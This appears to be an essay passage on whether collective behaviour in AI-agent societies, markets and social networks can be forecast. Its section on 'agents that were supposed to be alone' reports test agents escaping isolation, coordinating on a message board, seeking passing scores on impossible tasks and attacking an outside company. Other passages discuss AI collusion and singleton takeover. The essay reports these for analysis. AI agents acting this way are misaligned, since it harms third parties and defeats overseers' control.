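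The majority force may not decline with group size in every model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three other models, including GPT-5 mini, and found that the force stayed the same or rose slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500. If that holds for more capable models, very large groups of them could agree on arbitrary matters without a leader, and could also all make the same mistake.

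When the majority force is strong (high β) and the agents start with random opinions, they will almost certainly all agree before long, but each opinion is equally likely to win. A forecaster who knows the initial opinions can predict the winner better, unless the group is almost evenly split. If greater capability does strengthen the majority force, it makes agreement easier to forecast but does little to help predict which opinion will win.

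### Does greater capability lead to worse outcomes?

The most direct claim that smarter agents make a worse society comes from *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), which studies a version of the crowded-bar problem. Seven agents repeatedly competed for a resource that overloaded if more than a fixed number tried to use it at once. The agents ran on very small and now very old language models, such as GPT-2.

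Johnson compared five set-ups. In the simplest, each agent tossed a weighted coin to decide whether to try. More sophisticated versions added learning from rewards, a mixture of different models, or both, and the last also had a tendency to form groups. The weighted coin caused the fewest overloads when the capacity was less than about half the population, but the two most sophisticated set-ups did best when it was more than half.

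But the weighted coin has a big advantage. Johnson set its probability to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so on average exactly the right number try. The other agents know neither number, although the experiment's code uses the capacity when it turns their predictions into actions. The importance of this is clear if we compare the weighted coin with an ordinary fair coin, which requires no intelligence and no knowledge of the capacity. These are the probabilities of an overload with seven agents:

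| Number the resource can serve | Coin weighted to match the capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse than the weighted one up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards. Johnson found the same crossover for his sophisticated agents. He notes that in the most sophisticated set-up, the average number of agents who tried stayed at three or four even when there was room for more. With a capacity of one, that set-up overloaded 91.5% of the time, close to the fair coin's 94%. Much of the crossover may therefore arise because about half the agents tried regardless of capacity, and have little to do with their sophistication.

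Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations give all the cars identical cheap software. That would work if someone programmed the number of cars and stations into the software, but the same person could also give those numbers to more intelligent cars.

Identical agents that learned from rewards did worst when the resource was scarce, because all seven could end up moving together. Learning agents that formed groups usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which limited how many could move at once. This reduced overloads when the resource was scarce and slightly increased them when it was plentiful. Johnson's code, rather than the agents, set the rules for forming and leaving these groups. None of the five set-ups compared more capable language models with less capable ones.

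Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, compared larger and smaller models in groups of three or four agents, which were told the size of the group and the capacity of the resource they shared. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by flipping a weighted coin would overload it in 31.25%.

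The gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence. Mori and Johnson report no significance test for it, and they warn that their 43 runs varied several things at once. One was the personality they assigned to each agent. In groups of three with room for one, all running on larger models, cautious agents caused overloads in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. That difference is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models, so a slightly different mix of personalities might be enough to produce the gap.

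Two of the paper's figures also cannot both be right if they come from the same runs. With four agents and room for two, an overload requires at least three agents to go, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents in its four-agent runs with larger models into a category of 42 agents whose average was only 21%.

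The weighted coin is also a poor standard for agents that want to win. Each agent gained a point for going when there was no overload or staying away when there was one, and otherwise lost a point. An agent that expects exactly two of the other three to go will lose a point whether it goes and causes an overload or stays away and prevents one, so it has no reason to prevent it. In the equilibrium where all four agents go with the same probability, that probability is about 0.65, and they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. Perfectly rational but selfish agents could therefore do about as badly as the smaller models did.

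*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from two-player games that models played without a central coordinator. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better than the Nash equilibrium in nearly all types of game, and Gemini achieved the best possible joint result in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse in some games where individual and joint interests conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Among the smaller open models, size did not predict success. The paper did not test the two frontier models in larger teams because of the cost, so the result may not hold for large groups.

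There is quite possibly no simple trend. In simulations of a similar game with much simpler agents, *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* found that agents with few possible strategies did worse than chance, those with more did better than chance, and those with a very large number did about as well as chance.

### Foreseeing the crowd from inside it

A society that does badly may be easy to forecast. In Mori and Johnson's groups of three optimists, someone who predicted an overload in every round would have been right 89% of the time. Three agents deciding by weighted coin flips would cause an overload in 26% of rounds, so the best simple forecast, that there will be no overload, would be right only 74% of the time. Even if greater capability leads to more overloads, they will not necessarily be harder to foresee.

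The researchers told some agents that they were optimistic and expected the bar not to be too crowded. These agents kept going to the bar even though they could see how many agents had gone in recent rounds. Because they had been told what to expect, their choices don't show whether they lacked foresight.

Johnson's experiment comes closer to asking agents to forecast their own population. Each language model receives a list of digits, the numbers of agents that tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. These probabilities serve as a forecast of demand, which some agents tend to act on and others tend to act against. When the resource could serve only one agent, those that acted on the forecast won 84% of the time in the set-up with groups.

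That success need not reflect skill, because an agent also wins by holding back when there is an overload. If the other six each try about half the time, an agent that always holds back will win about 89% of rounds. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 7 gives only a 25% chance that demand will be 0 or 1, so an agent that acts on it will usually hold back. The models' input also gave no indication that the digits described a population, let alone one that included the models.

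In a better test, researchers would tell the agents what they are forecasting. They could ask each member of a saved population how likely every outcome is, and compare the answers with the outcomes of several hundred reruns. In the majority-following experiment with evenly split opinions, for example, a good answer would be that the group will almost certainly agree and that each side has about a 50% chance of winning. The researchers could then show the agents' forecasts to the whole population in half of the runs. If the forecasts were accurate only in the runs where they were hidden, the agents would understand their society but not how seeing the forecasts changes it.

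## Records of real networks, markets and agent platforms

Experimenters can restart a small society many times, but none of the experiments described so far produced anything as large as a market crash. Real networks and markets do produce events that large, though usually without a second run for comparison. Their records also give some idea of whether people foresaw the type of event, how likely it was, or the particular instance.

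### Cascades that have already started

Most things people share online are reshared little or not at all, so a forecaster who always predicts a small cascade of reshares is nearly always right but not useful. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) asked instead whether a cascade that had reached a given size would double. They took photos posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013 and followed each for 28 days. About half of the cascades that reached any given size went on to double, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

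A simple statistical model used the first five reshares of a photo to predict whether it would reach ten, with 79.5% accuracy across 150,572 photos. The timing of the early reshares was the most useful information, giving 78.0% accuracy by itself, while the photo's content and caption gave only 55.8%. Predictions also improved as reshares accumulated, so it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

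Facebook also provided something close to Music Lab's parallel worlds, because different people often upload the same photo. Copies of one photo usually had very unequal success. The researchers gave a model data on the beginnings of ten cascades of the same photo and had it predict which would grow largest. It was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The cascades' early progress therefore often revealed which copy would spread most, even though the photo was the same in all ten.

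These are instance forecasts, but they don't look far ahead. A forecast made at five reshares covers only the first doubling, to ten. Reaching 5,000 takes about ten doublings, so if half of all cascades double at each stage, only about one in 1,000 of those that reach five reshares will get there. Cheng and colleagues also found that the first few reshares were less informative about how far a cascade would go when they compared only cascades that became large.

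### Predicting size in advance

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often people would retweet a post before anyone had retweeted it. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They measured success by R², the share of the variance in retweet counts that the forecasts explain. It ranges from 0 for always predicting the average to 1 for perfect forecasts.

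The tweets' content gave an R² below 0.05, while basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the number of retweets on the author's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. The earlier retweets alone predicted almost as well as all the other facts combined.

Forecasts like these can still be very accurate about how posts of a certain kind do on average, yet badly wrong about most of the large ones. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study by Eytan Bakshy and others, whose model explained only about a third of the variance in individual cascades, but whose predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about 0.98.

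Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on a network of seven million members to test whether better data could close the gap. They used the standard cascade model, with more appealing items having a different probability of being passed on. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting members and 800 levels of appeal, eight billion in all. Their ideal forecaster knew exactly who had started each cascade and how appealing the item was.

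When all items were equally appealing, this forecaster reached an R² of about 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% around its average, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the appeal of every item. The researchers think this is because more appealing items produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more by chance. Errors in estimating appeal lowered R² further. In one set-up with equally appealing items, raising the error from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

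Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits on prediction are not far above what they achieved with real tweets. That seems right for forecasters who know about posts and authors but little about readers. In the simulation, chance determines whether each neighbour passes an item on, but a real reader may ignore a post because she is asleep or saw the same joke yesterday. A superintelligent mind that knew such things could predict some of the behaviour that is random in the simulation. But it would need to know them about a great many readers before the post appeared.

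R² is also a harsh measure, because a few giant cascades dominate it. If 999 posts get three retweets each and one gets 3,000, a forecaster who predicts three for every post is exactly right about 99.9% of them but has an R² of about zero. That harshness is appropriate if the giant cascades are what a society wants to foresee.

### Why both results can be true

The two results, 80% accuracy and less than half the variance explained, answer different questions and come from forecasts made at different times. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) shows why the timing matters. It models a news cascade that could reach at most 80 people. After the first event, the model gave two likely outcomes, that the cascade would die out almost at once or that it would reach about 65 people, and nothing at that stage could show which would happen. After more events, only a large cascade remained likely. A forecaster could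 therefore give odds at the start and later come close to predicting how that particular cascade would end.

An item's early speed helps predict its popularity but explains little about it. *Predictability of Popularity* (Shulman, Sharma and Cosley, 2016) used data on the first five people to adopt songs, photos, books and web links on four sites to predict whether each item would end up in the more popular half. Accuracy was as high as 83% on Twitter, and models trained on one site worked about as well on the others. But among items that had spread equally fast so far, accuracy fell below 65% on every site. The models had mostly learned that items that spread fast keep spreading. This may be enough for an early warning, but it gives little guidance on which posts to worry about before they start spreading.

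### Has the ceiling moved?

Later studies report better forecasts, but their scores are hard to compare with an R² of 0.48. In *Scalable Privacy-Compliant Virality Prediction on Twitter*, Kowalczyk and Larsen (2018) used only information available when a tweet is posted and claimed to rank tweets by popularity better than earlier methods, though a method can rank tweets well and still be far off on how popular each one becomes. *Incomplete Gamma Integrals for Deep Cascade Prediction* (2021) reports an average error of about 25% in predicting a cascade's size at 24 hours, but its method needs data from the cascade's first six hours.

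*Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to predict popularity without early reshares. The researchers counted a Reddit post as viral if it was roughly in the top tenth of its community. Their model flagged 53% of the viral posts. Of the posts it flagged, 32% were viral, compared with 9.7% of all posts, which makes it useful for choosing posts to watch despite its many errors. The test was easier than real forecasting because the researchers mixed posts from 2021 to 2023 at random instead of training on earlier posts and testing on later ones.

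The model's forecasts improved only slightly when it was given the topics with sudden jumps in Wikipedia readership over the previous week, as a measure of public attention. Telling the model which year a post came from helped more, because the usual level of engagement changed from year to year.

Platform changes limit how long forecasts of a general pattern stay useful. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) predicts the shape of a post's rise on X, but not which posts will rise or how far. The researchers warn that their estimates apply only to the three months in which they collected data, because X often revises the algorithm that decides what people see.

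The design of a network also affects how predictable it is. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) simulated threshold cascades and tried to predict their sizes in advance. Their predictions explained an average of 32% of the variance when links were random, and 46% when a few members had very many links. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulated four platforms. The quality of what users saw varied substantially from run to run in only one set-up, a TikTok-like platform that promoted whatever was already popular.

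### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders already react much faster than people, and on 6 May 2010 they took part in a crash that was mostly over within half an hour. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

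| New York time | What happened, according to the official account |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | An investment company's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have been buying, start selling too. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
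| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then begins to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | Many automated systems withdraw from trading shares. Over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a cent or at $100,000. |

The selling program sold faster when trading volume was high, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders quickly pass the same contracts around. Suppose each contract the program sold led to 12 trades in the next minute. Since the program sold 9% of the volume, its own sales would produce 108% of the previous minute's volume, and it would sell faster every minute even if no new seller arrived. With eight trades per contract, the loop would die out. A rule that worked well on calmer days could therefore cause trouble without any false belief being involved.

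Critics dispute how much the program mattered. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, replied that the program made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. Nanex, a market-data company, concluded from the program's trades that it had mostly waited for buyers and had done most of its selling after the price hit bottom. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but several economists doubt that his orders caused the crash. The police explained the Toyokawa bank run within days, but experts with detailed electronic records still disagreed years later about what had set off this crash.

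This kind of danger was well known. An official inquiry had already blamed automatic selling for part of the much larger crash of October 1987, and the safeguard that stopped E-mini trading existed because the exchange expected chain reactions. A crash was also visibly more likely than usual that afternoon. Worries about Greek debt had made prices unstable, and by 2:30 the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than half their early-morning value.

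After the crash, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara made the best-known claim that someone could have predicted it. They reported that their measure of one-sided trading had reached extreme levels in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied in 2014 that the measure had peaked afterwards. Even if the first group was right, a warning that trading is dangerously one-sided would indicate only how likely a crash was that afternoon, not the minute it would happen or how far prices would fall.

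Much smaller crashes happen often enough that they can be forecast well as a type of event. Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds.

Superintelligent traders would probably not use a selling rule that ignores the price, but they might still each try to leave a falling market before the others, like depositors in a bank run. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that the high-frequency traders had not changed how they traded as prices fell. If so, someone who had measured their reactions on ordinary days could have used the results to study how a crash would unfold. Superintelligent traders might be harder to study this way, since they could recognise a crash as unusual and change their behaviour.

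### Moltbook and the missing conversation

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in January 2026. It gave researchers records of far more agents than any experiment had, and they found surprisingly little conversation among the agents.

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed about 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from Moltbook's first months. They report that 93.5% of the posts received no reply. Discussions with several participants tended to centre on a few extremely active agents. They scored each discussion from 0 to 1 by how evenly active its participants were across the whole site. A discussion with three participants would score 0.25 if two of them had each joined one discussion and the third had joined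 ten. Moltbook averaged 0.41, against 0.52 for two Reddit communities and 0.69 for people talking face to face at a conference.

Some of this silence may be ordinary. Kowalczyk and Larsen note that 85% of the tweets they collected had never been retweeted, although a retweet is different from a reply. Missing data may also explain some of it. Lu and colleagues' posts and comments came from separate collections, and the comments seem to come from a dataset that covers only about a month, whereas the posts continue into March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts 19 million comments on just over four million posts, more than three times as many comments per post as Lu and colleagues had. If they lacked many of the comments, they would have counted some answered posts as unanswered.

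The researchers conclude that the pattern of connections between agents limits collective behaviour more than the agents' intelligence does. In experiments with 22 language models, they decided which agents would talk to one another, then measured how many came to support a proposed rule about stating one's confidence. The equality score was nearly the same for every model, as expected, because the researchers had assigned the discussion groups. But in the same arrangement, support for the rule ranged from almost no agents with one model to almost all agents with others. A forecaster would therefore need to know how the agents respond as well as who talks to whom.

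Even such a forecaster could give only the odds near a tipping point, as in Baumann and Starnini's networks. Lu and colleagues ran a separate simulation of simple agents in groups of three, with 10% of the agents following a new norm at the start. By the end, either about 1% or about 96% of the population followed it, and no run finished between 30% and 70%.

Collective patterns can form even when conversation is shallow. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Agents may be able to do this without long discussions, by reading popular posts and watching the votes.

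It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society without human participants, but people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. Early on, the security company Wiz reported that an exposed database had revealed access keys for huge numbers of agents, which outsiders could have used to control those agents. Lu and colleagues found that 35.2% of the agents with profiles were linked to verified X accounts, which they take as a sign of human operators. Such a link suggests that a person is responsible for the agent, but not that the person wrote its posts.

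Lu and colleagues also looked for groups of accounts under common control. Of the active agents, 66.1% showed at least one of four warning signs, 37.0% showed at least two, and fewer than 0.1% showed three. One of the most common signs was posting several times within seconds, which is suspicious in a person but normal for software, so the true share of coordinated accounts could be almost anything in this range. If people started many of Moltbook's fashions, forecasting them would have required forecasting what the agents' owners would do, and the records would be weaker evidence of what a society of AI agents does by itself.

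### Agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

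One agent opened the board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had sent more than 1,000 messages. Many of them also had impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in getting the test to give them a passing score anyway. Agents had set up another board about five hours earlier, but it received far fewer messages. The investigators do not explain why the later board attracted more. A few early visitors may have made the difference, as early downloads did in Music Lab.

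The agents soon became organised. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board were working on the attack. These numbers are approximate, because the investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts.

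The growth of a large organisation out of one request for help is a better example of emergence than the attack, which was deliberate by the time hundreds of agents were working on it and so was not strictly emergent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues, had already listed unwanted cooperation between AI systems as one of three main ways that groups of them could cause harm. OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents also suggests that it did not want to find out what they would do together. But it did not foresee this incident, and by its own later account it discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

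Tests of isolated agents probably wouldn't have predicted it, because an agent working alone has no board to join. A better test would have shown boards with 10, 50 or 500 participants to saved copies of an agent and measured how often the copies joined in. Testers could then have used the results in the same kind of calculation that predicted cascades among Baumann and Starnini's agents. They would first have had to think of the board, but even without doing so they could have forecast more broadly that some agents would find a way to communicate.

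The agents inside this society could see more of it than the outsiders could, although in theory forecasting a society is easier for an outsider. Any agent that read the board on 10 July could see how many others had joined and what they were planning. The people running the test could have stopped it, but they did not know the society existed.

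## What a superintelligent collective could do that a human society cannot

Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos limits what even a superintelligence can predict. A common reply is that intelligence is more useful for steering the world than for predicting it. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can control it. Similarly, people build roofs to protect themselves from storms they cannot forecast a year ahead.

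Steering a society can require much less foresight than predicting it. Suppose a society's deviation from a calm state doubles every day, and its members can measure the deviation to within one unit. If they do nothing, a deviation of one unit grows to about a million units in 20 days. If they measure and correct it every day, it never exceeds two units, and they never have to look more than a day ahead.

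In a society of superintelligent minds, every member can try to steer the others, and members with different aims will push in different directions. Traders who have bet on a crash will not help to prevent it, and a member who doesn't want to be steered can make its choices at random. Steering is therefore most promising for events that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as a run on a sound bank. Even then, a society that damps every cascade also slows down true warnings and good ideas, which may look much like rumours when they start to spread.

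### Trial runs by copies

Digital minds could also copy their whole society and run the copy ahead of events to see what happens. The main obstacle is computing power. Suppose the society uses 90% of its computing power to live and the other 10% to run a fully detailed copy of itself. The copy has only one ninth of the computing power it needs to keep up, so it takes nine days to simulate one. To run ten times faster than events, it would have to be ninety times simpler than the original. Even if the society used half its computing power for the copy, the copy would have to be ten times simpler to run at that speed.

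A single run also shows only one possible history. If the true risk of a crash tomorrow is 1%, it takes about 1,000 runs to estimate that risk to within 0.6 percentage points 95% of the time. The society would need copies 90,000 times simpler than itself to finish those runs in a tenth of a day with 10% of its computing power. That may be possible if a few measured response functions can replace the members, as they did for Baumann and Starnini's agents. This substitution is riskier when predicting a crash, because members may then think harder than usual and do things that the simplified copies cannot.

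The members of a superintelligent collective could pause their own lives for a day and use all their computing power to simulate the next day. This would avoid any simplification, but it would take half their time, and the outside world would carry on during the pause.

The copy must also include the society's reaction to the result, because members who have heard a prediction may behave differently from copies that have not. The society could announce a different risk to the copies in each batch of runs and look for a fixed point, which is a risk that remains accurate after it is announced. If the reaction is continuous, about seven batches would be enough to find one to within a percentage point. But the copies would have to believe the announcement, and superintelligent copies might well notice that they live in a simplified world.

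Trial runs are probably more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting. The society could run 1,000 copies of itself with a new rule for halting trade and 1,000 without it. Errors that affect both sets equally would cancel out in the comparison, so a model too crude to predict the number of crashes might still show whether the rule reduces it. Human governments rarely have a copy of their society on which to test a policy.

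### Minds that can read each other's code

In a run on a sound bank, depositors withdraw because they cannot be sure what the others will do. Minds that are programs might be able to check what the other minds will do.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 point each. A pile-on is similar if each member gains a little by adding a rebuke but all would prefer that everyone showed restraint.

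In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains his more general result. Programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In matching pennies the only such payoffs are zero for both players, so reading code gives neither player an advantage.

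Programs that check for an exact match are fragile. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two of them will defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate if they search far enough, even though each needs a proof about what the other can prove.

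A program can also simulate its opponent and cooperate if the simulated opponent does. Two such programs can avoid simulating each other forever if each cooperates 5% of the time without running a simulation. The chain then ends after an average of 19 simulations, at a program that cooperates, so every program before it cooperates too. With three players, this method fails because the simulations multiply. A program that simulates both of the others 95% of the time starts an average of 1.9 simulations, each of which starts another 1.9, and by the tenth level there are over 600. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. A society whose members each ran trial copies of all the others would need a similar agreement on when to stop.

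Reading code makes good outcomes possible but does not rule out bad ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if fixed choices form an equilibrium in the original game, programs that always make those choices form one too. If all the other depositors have submitted programs that withdraw whatever happens, the last one should still withdraw. An outsider who knows only the payoffs may even find the society harder to forecast, because more outcomes are stable. A member who can read and run the programs is much better able to forecast it.

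Superintelligent minds might be too large to read in full, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much emerged as more successful programs spread. Near-copies may need to know very little about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program sees only a measure of how similar the other is to itself.

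AI systems can already often predict how a simple strategy will behave by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

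The researchers also told a model to be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to maximise its score, then had it write programs for the same game. In an evolutionary simulation based on the results, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, score-maximisers displaced both. Access to each other's code therefore did not ensure cooperation.

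The experiment also guaranteed that the code shown was the code that ran. In a real society, a mind could show one program and run another unless others could inspect its hardware. Cooper and colleagues also note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, though others can still simulate it.

### Cheap coordination

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs deciding how to cooperate to companies deciding whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get everyone to work towards the same goals. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to take over from both. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability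 to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, and that AIs able to merge in this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

If Dai is right, a superintelligent society might have few of the conflicts that lead to panics. But the argument works best for minds with explicit goals that they can combine. A neural network's goals may be spread throughout it in a form that even the network cannot extract. Punishing a program that breaks a promise could also be harder than punishing a person, because the program can copy itself elsewhere.

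Even if the members could enforce any agreement, they would still have to decide how to share the gains. Each would have a reason to hold out for more, and greater intelligence does not make one division obviously fair. Making coordination easier also makes it easier to coordinate on something harmful. If a thousand traders could agree within a second to stop selling, they could also agree that quickly to attack a currency.

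### One agent instead of many

If every member merged with the others, they would form what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton. *The Polarity Problem* describes another route to one, in which the first powerful AI system gains power so quickly that no rival has time to establish itself.

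A singleton could forbid bank runs, but its parts would still influence one another. Rumours and pile-ons might disappear, or they might just move inside it. Some evidence suggests that even a single AI model works a little like a society. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that several models wrote while working on 8,262 problems, using another model to classify it. After the researchers adjusted for length, the share of texts in which a model posed and answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before it answers, than for a similar model without that training. The share containing shifts in perspective was 21 percentage points higher.

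The researchers then strengthened a feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", inside a smaller model. This produced more back-and-forth in the model's reasoning, and its accuracy in an arithmetic game rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Conversational language seems to help these models reason, at least in this game. This doesn't show that they contain separate minds, because a single network wrote the whole text, much as a novelist writes dialogue.

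In the essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the vision of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and recombine the results. They also expect each copy to be able to start its own society.

Debate inside one mind should be less prone to false cascades than debate between minds. Each voice can read everything the earlier voices wrote, including their evidence, and none gains by misleading the rest. But the voices share the same blind spots, and an early mistake can mislead them all.

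Size also limits a merged mind. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. If one part of a planet-sized mind performs a billion steps a second, it completes 67 million of them in that time, so it must often act on a guess about what distant parts are doing. As a merged mind becomes larger and faster, its parts rely more on such guesses, which makes it more like the society it replaced.

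### Safeguards that need only type forecasts

Whether or not its members merge, a collective can protect itself against a kind of event without knowing when the next one will happen.

Limits on sharing are the simplest case. Suppose each member who accepts a rumour tells 20 others, and 6% of them accept it. Each believer then creates 1.2 new believers on average, so the rumour can spread through the whole society. If a rule lets members tell only 15 others, the average falls to 0.9 and the rumour eventually dies out.

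WhatsApp limited message forwarding in 2019, and in 2020 it restricted forwarding of messages that had already spread widely to one chat at a time. The company reported that the number of such messages then fell by 70%, though this figure does not measure how many people stopped believing false ones. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues found in 2019 that forwarding limits could greatly delay the spread of misinformation through public groups but not stop the most viral content.

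A delay's effect depends on what people do with the extra time. In a Twitter experiment by Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico, people about to post something offensive saw a message asking them to reconsider. The effect was small: they posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. But a delay can also work without changing anyone's mind. If a platform releases rebukes ten at a time and updates the public count after each batch, members who want the rebukes to stop at 100 cannot overshoot by more than a few, however fast they act.

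Trading halts have a mixed record. In the flash crash of 2010, prices began to recover after a five-second halt, but nobody can rerun that afternoon without the halt to test whether it caused the recovery. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading in shares for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers thought it had made the falls worse, because traders who saw a halt approaching rushed to sell before it began. Superintelligent traders would see a halt approaching sooner. A halt that starts at a random, undisclosed point would be harder to sell ahead of, and some exchanges already end their auctions at a random moment to make manipulation harder.

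Releasing a change in stages limits how many members make a mistake at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. The company had sent it to all its customers at the same time, and later began to release such updates in stages. A superintelligent collective could also use staged releases for new ideas and changes to its members' code. But a small first stage can miss a cascade that starts only when enough members are involved. If a slogan spreads rapidly only once 4% of members have adopted it, a test on 1% of them will not reveal the problem.

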